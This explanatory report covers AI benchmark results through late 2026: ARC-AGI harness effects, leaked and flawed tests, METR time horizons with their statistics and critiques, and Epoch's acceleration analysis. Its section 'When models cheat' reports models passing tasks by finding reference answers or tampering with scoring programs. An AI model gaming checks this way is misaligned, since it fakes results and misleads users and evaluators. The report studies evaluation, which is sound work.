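ARC-AGI-2 looked very hard for reasoning models at first. o3 scored 3.0% in 2025, and GPT-5 scored 9.9%. GPT-5.1 then scored 17.6%, and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released a month later, scored 52.9%. Scores rose more steadily after that. There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* lists 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 73.3% for GPT-5.4 in March and 85.0% for GPT-5.5 in April.

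A leap like this could come from fewer mistakes per step, without any new ability. A puzzle counts as solved only if the whole output grid is right, so one slip can ruin an otherwise correct solution. Under the step formula $p^n$, if a puzzle took 20 steps, raising step accuracy from 91.7% to 96.9% would lift the success rate from 17.6% to 52.9%. That gain in step accuracy is substantial, but much smaller than the jump in scores. The 20 steps are only an illustration, and OpenAI hasn't explained what changed.

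The first test in the series, ARC-AGI-1, uses simpler grid puzzles and is now saturated. Ten entries in ARC Prize's table since June 2026 have the same score on it, 98.5%. These entries come from three companies, so the remaining failures may have more to do with a few odd puzzles than with the models. On ARC-AGI-2, the three November flagships are within 2 points of each other, so that test is also close to saturation.

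### Slower progress on Humanity's Last Exam

With tools, scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose about 49 points in 19 months, from 24.9% for o3 to 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC-AGI-2 scores rose by more than 80 points in a year, between o3 and GPT-5.5.

Models also rank differently on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-6 Astra has the highest FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's September table, but its 57.2% on this test is below Claude Fable 5 (63.8%), Fable 5.1 (65.0%) and Opus 5 (63.6%). Obscure facts matter more on this test, and DeepSeek's V4 results showed that extra thinking is a poor substitute for missing knowledge.

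Tools make these scores harder to interpret. A model with web search can look up facts it doesn't know, which is a useful skill, but it may also find the test question and its answer online. The score therefore depends partly on how good the search tool is and which websites the evaluator blocks.

### One model on two harnesses

Early in 2026, the best models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

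OpenAI's researchers looked into Sol's low score and found two features of the official harness that made the games harder for it:

- After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.
- Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. In a long game, Sol therefore also lost the record of its early moves.

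OpenAI built a version of the harness that kept Sol's reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, a technique called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible. It trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in ChatGPT, so Sol was working in an unfamiliar setup under the official harness.

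The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, on what counts as fair. He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every user of a developer's interface. He concedes that different settings for different developers create "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are reported clearly.

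ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all developers and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives these scores, in per cent, on non-public games.

| Effort setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
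|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

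The top row also complicates OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning set to "none", the model should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still added more than 60 points. Most of the gain at that setting probably comes from how the adapter handles the visible history of the game.

The Standard results show how much good notes can help. Astra devised a compact shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of planned changes. These notes work between moves much as a chain of thought does within a single answer.

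Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement for two months.

ARC Prize's overall results table doesn't state which harness produced each score, so it's easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. Its ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter run, while its scores for Sol and Opus 5 match the earlier runs on the Standard harness. The November scores of 97.7% to 100% are therefore probably Provider Adapter results too, and comparing them with the earlier scores in the table exaggerates the progress since July.

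ARC Prize says that Astra has surpassed human parity on efficiency, measured by the number of actions used on each level. It tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a clear difference between people and AI.

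ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. ARC Prize also thinks that a general intelligence should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, where Astra still falls well short.

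High scores on static puzzles don't guarantee success in these games. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. The harness may again explain part of the gap, but these models were clearly far better at inferring a rule from examples than at discovering one by acting.

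### Flawed, leaked and changing tests

Like FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified has serious errors. It tests whether models can repair real software, and was one of the most widely cited coding tests until OpenAI published an audit in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that wrote a correct repair every time could therefore score only about 84%, unless its code happened to pass the faulty tests.

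The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass even a faulty test, so the highest scores may partly reflect memorization. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder alternative, leaked solutions through the later software history, which Sun and colleagues had to remove.

Cybersecurity results show how much older test material might raise scores. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because the models might have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version from flaws that became known between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol scored 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the whole drop can't be attributed to memory. Still, Astra's perfect score on the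 original test clearly didn't mean it could exploit almost any flaw.

Private questions are the best protection against leaks, which is one reason to give the ARC results more weight than the AIME scores. Fresh questions also work, but only for models whose training ended before the questions appeared. Neither method prevents saturation, so evaluators have to keep replacing tests. Few tests stay informative long enough to compare a 2024 model with a 2026 one. The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to allow such comparisons by combining many overlapping benchmarks on one scale.

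### The November 2026 releases

The developers of the November flagships have mostly switched to newer tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists the benchmarks in OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2. They mostly cover professional work, coding and scientific tasks, and do not include AIME, GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

On one of these, Agents' Last Exam, which gives partial credit for multi-step professional assignments, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had stepped in. If those nine were unusually easy or hard, they could account for part of the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra also beat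 the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points, and that comparison doesn't have this problem.

The company Artificial Analysis independently tests models and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The scores are from version 5.0.1 of the index, with each model at its highest effort setting. Fable's score is as given in Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

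| Model | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 |

Fable's lead depends on the effort setting. Mowshowitz notes that at "xhigh", one level below the maximum, Fable scores 62, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. The ranking also varies by subject. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra led on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research done on a computer, but came second to Fable 5.2 on a set of hard physics problems and on factual knowledge. On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, GPT-6.2 Astra was no better than GPT-6 Astra.

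Artificial Analysis also measured how often models guess when they don't know the answer to a factual question. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time in such cases. The Intelligence Index doesn't show this weakness directly, but the weakness matters for long tasks because a wrong guess early on can spoil later steps.

Even on this index, scores are hard to compare over time because they change between versions. In September, OpenAI's launch table listed GPT-6 Astra at 61.2 on version 4.1.1, but the same model scores 57 on version 5.0.1. OpenAI's best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 62 on version 5.0.1, a gain of 5 points. Measured against the September figure, the gain would look like less than 1 point.

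## The length of task that models can complete

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which is a more familiar unit than an index score. The 50% horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

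METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which explains that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. The best models then available almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours.

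### Timing people

METR introduced a set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families. They are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems, and range from a few seconds of work to about 30 hours. One of the easiest is looking up a fact on the web. A typical long task is like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Every task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

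METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Usually about four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times and leaves out the failures. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes and a fourth gives up, the length of the task is

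$$(30 \times 60 \times 120)^{1/3} = 60 \text{ minutes}$$

The ordinary average would be 70 minutes. A geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, which is useful when people's times differ by multiples.

Like the models, these people are new to the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to work that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

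### Running the models

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness for it and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each test task, up to a limit on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR also checks that the token limit wasn't too low. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

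The time a model takes doesn't count toward its time horizon, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a whole program in one go.

METR's measure of task length is meant for work in which later steps depend on earlier ones, so a long list of separate problems doesn't count as a long task. METR treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do them at once.

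### From success rates to a horizon

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of completing a whole task that takes a person time $t$, and $h$ is its 50% horizon. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 at 50% and about 1.386 at 80%. The slope $\beta$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ to the model's successes and failures. It gives each task in a large family less weight, so a family of nine similar tasks counts only about three times as much as a single unrelated task.

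Take a model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6.

1. At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1, and $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$.
2. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6 to the log-odds, so reaching 1.386 takes 1.386 / 0.6 ≈ 2.31 halvings.
3. The 80% horizon is therefore $120 / 2^{2.31} \approx 24$ minutes.

The same curve gives the model's chance of success at any other length.

| Time a person needs | Chance of success |
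|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The success rate falls much more slowly here than under Ord's half-life model, which would give this agent about a 6% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

The 80% horizon is very sensitive to the slope. If the slope is 0.4 and the 50% horizon stays the same, the 80% horizon drops from 24 minutes to 11. METR's first estimates of the 50% and 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a slope of about 0.4, and its estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply about 0.7. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliable they are.

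METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In the example, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. Measuring it properly would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

A model's repeated runs on the same task mostly agree, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of completing every task of that length. When GPT-5's estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third.

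METR's formula is a simplified form of item response theory, which statisticians use to score school tests. They normally estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability together, from right and wrong answers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains that METR instead sets a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it. METR then has to estimate only the model's ability, which it can express directly as a length of time. This also means that one model's horizon doesn't depend on how other models did. However, the result is only as good as human time is at predicting what AI finds difficult.

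### From minutes to hours

The first five estimates below come from METR's January 2026 release. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
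| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

METR computes these intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve, so the intervals mostly reflect which tasks happen to be in the set.

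The intervals for neighbouring models overlap a lot, so the table is poor evidence that, for example, GPT-5's horizon was 1.8 times o3's. The overall rise is clear, though, because even the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 25 times the top of GPT-4's.

The January figures in the table predate METR's March 2026 correction, which fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the fitting method that discourages extreme curves. Lee's figure for Opus 4.6 dates from April. With the full 20% reduction, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 4 hours 16 minutes. That reduction is small compared with the intervals, and it hardly affects the trend, since the horizon doubled about 6.5 times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 and a 20% cut removes only about a third of one doubling.

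METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The figure supports only the conclusion that the model had reached the top of the range METR could measure. Some enthusiasts on social media drew a stronger one, taking the result as a sign that AI was "taking off", according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

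METR's chart also omits some leading models. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

### How quickly the horizon doubles

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date. The result depends on the release date where the line starts and on which tasks METR uses. The old tasks below are the 170 that METR used until January 2026, and the new tasks are the 228 that replaced them.

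| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The new-task figure for 2019 onwards still uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR didn't retest those models. The 89-day figure covers the shortest period and has no published interval, so it deserves the least confidence. All the figures predate the March correction.

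The doubling time since 2023 is about a fifth shorter with METR's new set of tasks, even though most of the tasks are the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. This lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. The trend is steeper because the estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones. METR thinks the new set probably has a slightly different spread of difficulty, but considers it an improvement overall.

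METR changed its testing software at the same time. On the old tasks, the new software raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered o3's from 94 to 78. On the new tasks, the three models METR tested with both the old and new software had nearly the same horizons with each. The change of tasks therefore probably explains most of the difference in the trend.

METR estimates each model's horizon without using the model's release date, so the method doesn't assume exponential growth. In its 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential trend fitted the data much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR hasn't tried to estimate a ceiling, because small differences in the early part of a curve that levels off can lead to very different ceilings.

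### Too few long tasks

The estimates have become less certain as the horizons have grown. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more.

By a rough calculation, chance in the choice of 31 tasks would give a 95% interval from less than half the model's true horizon to more than twice it. The calculation assumes that all the tasks are close to that horizon, that the model either always or never succeeds on each one, and that METR knows the slope is exactly 0.6. Under these assumptions, one extra success would raise the estimate by about 16%. In practice, METR also has to estimate the slope, and some of the 31 tasks are far from the horizon.

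The extra long tasks lowered the top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the top of its interval was 5.5 times the estimate. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has few failures to fit the curve to. The curve then reaches 50% near or beyond the length of the longest tasks, where its position depends mainly on the shape METR assumes for it.

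Measuring better models therefore requires longer tasks. If four people attempt a 30-hour task, METR has to pay for up to 120 hours of skilled work, and it gets no measured time for the task if none of them succeeds.

### When models cheat

Some models get a passing score without doing the task, for example by finding the reference answer or tampering with the program that scores the work. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored this cheating.

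Every way of scoring runs in which the model cheated has a problem. Counting them as failures gives the lowest horizon, but assumes that the model couldn't have done the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the highest horizon and credits the model with work it didn't do. Dropping them makes the horizon too long if the model cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it, because it would probably have failed many of those tasks.

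The effect is so large because the logistic curve is fairly flat. At a slope of 0.6, multiplying the horizon by 24, roughly the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours, is equivalent to raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 50% to 94%. Such an increase is possible if Sol cheats on many of the long tasks. The two higher figures, 71 and 270 hours, are also extrapolations, because the longest tasks in the set take about 30 hours.

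I think the lowest figure is the best estimate of what Sol demonstrably did, though it may understate what the model could have done if it had stuck to the task. Both matter to users, since an agent that fakes a result on a long job may be worse than one that admits failure.

By late 2026, METR had become more guarded about the measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills are getting harder to measure.

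### Realistic tasks and typical people

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticises METR's chart, which many people read as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. He argues that the tasks are unrealistic and objects to METR's choice of human testers.

METR accepts much of the first point. It describes its tasks as far "cleaner" than real work, because they are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can check. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's normal work.

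METR and its critics disagree less about the tasks than about what the trend on them shows. If horizons on messy work are always shorter than those on clean work by the same factor, they double just as fast. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizon lengths. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026, argues instead that the gap between the benchmark and real research work is widening.

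Slower human testers make every task look longer, so a model that completes those tasks gets a longer horizon. METR says its times are probably too long compared with those of professionals who do equivalent work and already know the project. If such a professional needs a third of the time, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to four hours of that person's work.

But an error of this kind does not change the doubling time. If every human time is three times too long, every model's horizon is too, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that a METR researcher has replied to criticism of the method and maintains that the central findings hold up.

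In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a re-analysis from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) pointed out that METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes humans as exact, even when it comes from a handful of people or an expert's guess. Allowing for this uncertainty made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider.

A consistent bias in METR's times would distort the horizons much more. If the times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 hours or about 28.

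ErnestScribbler also accounted for people who tried a task and failed, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This is probably because people who fail would have needed longer than those who succeed, so leaving them out makes the tasks look shorter than they are. This bias is in the opposite direction to the one METR describes, and it isn't clear which is larger.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. AI wrote nearly all the code, so the exact figures should be read with some caution, but one would expect this result from the arithmetic of a constant error.

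METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could still bias the trend. If the people who did the short tasks were typical but those who did the long tasks were twice as fast, a task listed at eight hours would take a typical person 16. METR's estimate of GPT-4's horizon would be right, but its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 would be half the true length. The horizon would have doubled 7.5 times between the two models instead of 6.5, and the true doubling time would be about 13% shorter than METR's. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

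### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, a longer task might not be harder for AI. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Under that assumption, going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 using the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They kept the logistic curve but replaced $\log_2 t$ with a flexible function of it, the same for every model, which could rise steeply in some places and slowly in others. The fitted function was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which also makes Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon hard to estimate precisely. Difficulty therefore increases much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than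 from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

A more flexible curve always fits the data it was fitted to at least as well as a simpler one, so they also checked its predictions. They fitted it to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every family had been left out once. The more flexible curve was more accurate than a straight-line version on all 12 of their measures, though some of the measures overlap heavily.

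Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. For some of them, the new horizon was outside METR's 95% interval. A small gain in ability can move such a model across much of the flat region, so its horizon may jump from 4 minutes to 15 while its success rates barely change. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The finding therefore casts more doubt on interpretations of progress in the GPT-4 era than on the recent horizons of several hours.

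Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and one of their results partly supports METR. Their method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. After they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart as closely as possible, the two sets of points matched almost exactly ($R^2$ = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

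An earlier study, *BRIDGE* (2026), gives more support for using human time as a measure of task difficulty. It estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from models' results and compared it with the logarithm of the human time. A straight line explained 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty went with about 2.26 times as much human time. This doesn't contradict the flat region, because a line can fit well over a range from seconds to a day and still be wrong in the middle.

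*BRIDGE* uses that line in reverse, to estimate from models' results how long people would need for tasks that nobody has timed, including the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and the professional assignments in GDPval. The flat region makes this risky. If tasks of 3 minutes and 25 minutes are about equally hard for models, their results can't be used to tell whether a new task would take a person 3 minutes or 25. The relation also comes from METR's mostly technical tasks and may not hold for other professions. METR found only a weak link between human time and models' success on tasks about understanding videos.

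The same problem could return at the top of the scale, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours. If tasks of 40 hours and 160 hours are about equally hard for models, a modest improvement could quadruple the horizon. If difficulty rises more steeply there, the horizon could seem to stall while models keep improving. Nguyen and Fithian therefore recommend publishing a plot of estimated difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, so that readers can see whether difficulty rises slowly or steeply over the range a new model has crossed.

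## Whether progress has sped up, and what forecasters infer

The best AI models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 on the broadest public measure, and the public evidence for that change is fairly strong. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. METR thinks the main cause is AI's help with the research. The speed-up METR found is harder to check because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, and public results from the industry as a whole don't clearly show a second acceleration.

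### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on overlaps between benchmarks. Suppose GPT-4 and o1 took the same easy test, and o1 and GPT-5 took the same hard one. o1's results then link GPT-4 to GPT-5, even if those two share no test.

The index uses item response theory, the method from school testing that METR simplified for its time horizons. Each model $i$ has an ability $m_i$. Each benchmark $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a slope $a_j$, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

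$$\sigma\big(a_j(m_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds a separate index for mathematics by applying the same formula to individual questions.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 140 would score 50%, and models at 150, 160 and 170 would score 73%, 88% and 95%. The step from 140 to 150 adds 23 percentage points but the step from 160 to 170 adds only 7, so the index can keep rising steadily while scores on any one test flatten.

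Only differences in ability affect the formula, so Epoch has to choose the scale, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 150 is therefore not 15% better than one at 130 in any useful sense. Other values would stretch or shift the scale without changing the ratio between two rates of progress. That ratio does depend on the assumed shape of the curve, however, and there is no independent way to confirm that 10 points near 120 represent as much progress as 10 points near 150.

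The early scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 125.8, with an interval of 114.6 to 132.7, while o1 has a narrower interval of 139.9 to 143.8. Epoch extended the index back to December 2021 but advises caution with anything before 2023.

### Fitting a line that bends once

To find out whether the pace changed, one can fit the best scores over time with a line that bends at one date:

$$y = a + bt + d\,\max(0,\ t - \tau)$$

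Here $y$ is the index score, $t$ is time and $\tau$ is the date of the bend. The score rises by $b$ points a year before that date and by $b + d$ afterwards. The software tries different dates and keeps the one that gives the smallest total squared error.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it becomes a straight line when $d$ is zero. In its 2026 check, Epoch therefore chose between the two using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. With $n$ models, $k$ parameters and a total squared error of $R$, the criterion is $n \ln(R/n) + k \ln n$, and a lower value is better. For 20 models, the bent line's two extra parameters have to cut the squared error by at least 26% for it to score better than the straight line.

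Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it. The 20-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 took less than 14 months, but would have taken two and a half years at the earlier pace. METR's time horizons had a similar but smaller change, growing about 40% faster from October 2024.

### Did reasoning models cause it?

Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, five months after the index began rising faster, so that model can't have started the acceleration.

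The fitting method may explain the early date. If the two parts of the line have to meet, the line can't represent a sudden jump. Suppose progress continued at 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped by 3 points when reasoning models arrived, and then continued at 15 points a year. The later line, extended backwards, would meet the earlier one 3/(15 − 8) ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months, before the jump. The best-fitting bend would fall around April 2024, though nothing changed until September.

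It's also possible that progress sped up before o1-preview. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored only 1.5 points higher. Then Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, reached 132.3 in May. Its interval runs from 125.2 to 134.0, though, so much of that rise could be error in one model's score. With so few record-setting models in 2024, the fitted date could easily be wrong by several months. The October date in METR's data fits the arrival of reasoning models better, but it also comes from few models.

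Two OpenAI models from April 2025 give more direct evidence than either date. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training of this kind, two days before o3. GPT-4.1 scored 137.4 and o3 scored 146.8, and their intervals don't overlap. The 9.4-point gap is more than a year of progress at the old pace. GPT-4.1 scored 9 points higher than GPT-4o, released 11 months earlier, so OpenAI's models without reasoning training were improving by about 10 points a year, not much faster than the earlier trend.

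Reasoning models also kept improving quickly after their first jump. From o1 in December 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the index rose by 11.7 points, or about 13 points a year. The extremes of the two models' intervals allow a rate from about 8 to 20 points a year, so this comparison alone can't establish that the faster pace lasted.

These comparisons suggest that the methods behind reasoning models probably caused much of the acceleration. They can't separate the effects of each method because, as Epoch points out, developers expanded reinforcement learning, gave models more inference compute and had them write reasoning tokens, all within the same few months.

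### Four measures and one exception

In April 2026, Epoch checked for acceleration on four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola.

To compare the curves, Epoch fitted each one to the data up to a certain date and measured how well it predicted the next six months. Epoch then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

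On all the measures except WeirdML, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, so the data don't show whether the pace changed once or is still increasing.

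A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

The measures that show faster progress cover mainly programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

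### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Zinner (2026) reports in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that METR's investigation at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team saw scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic held back a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

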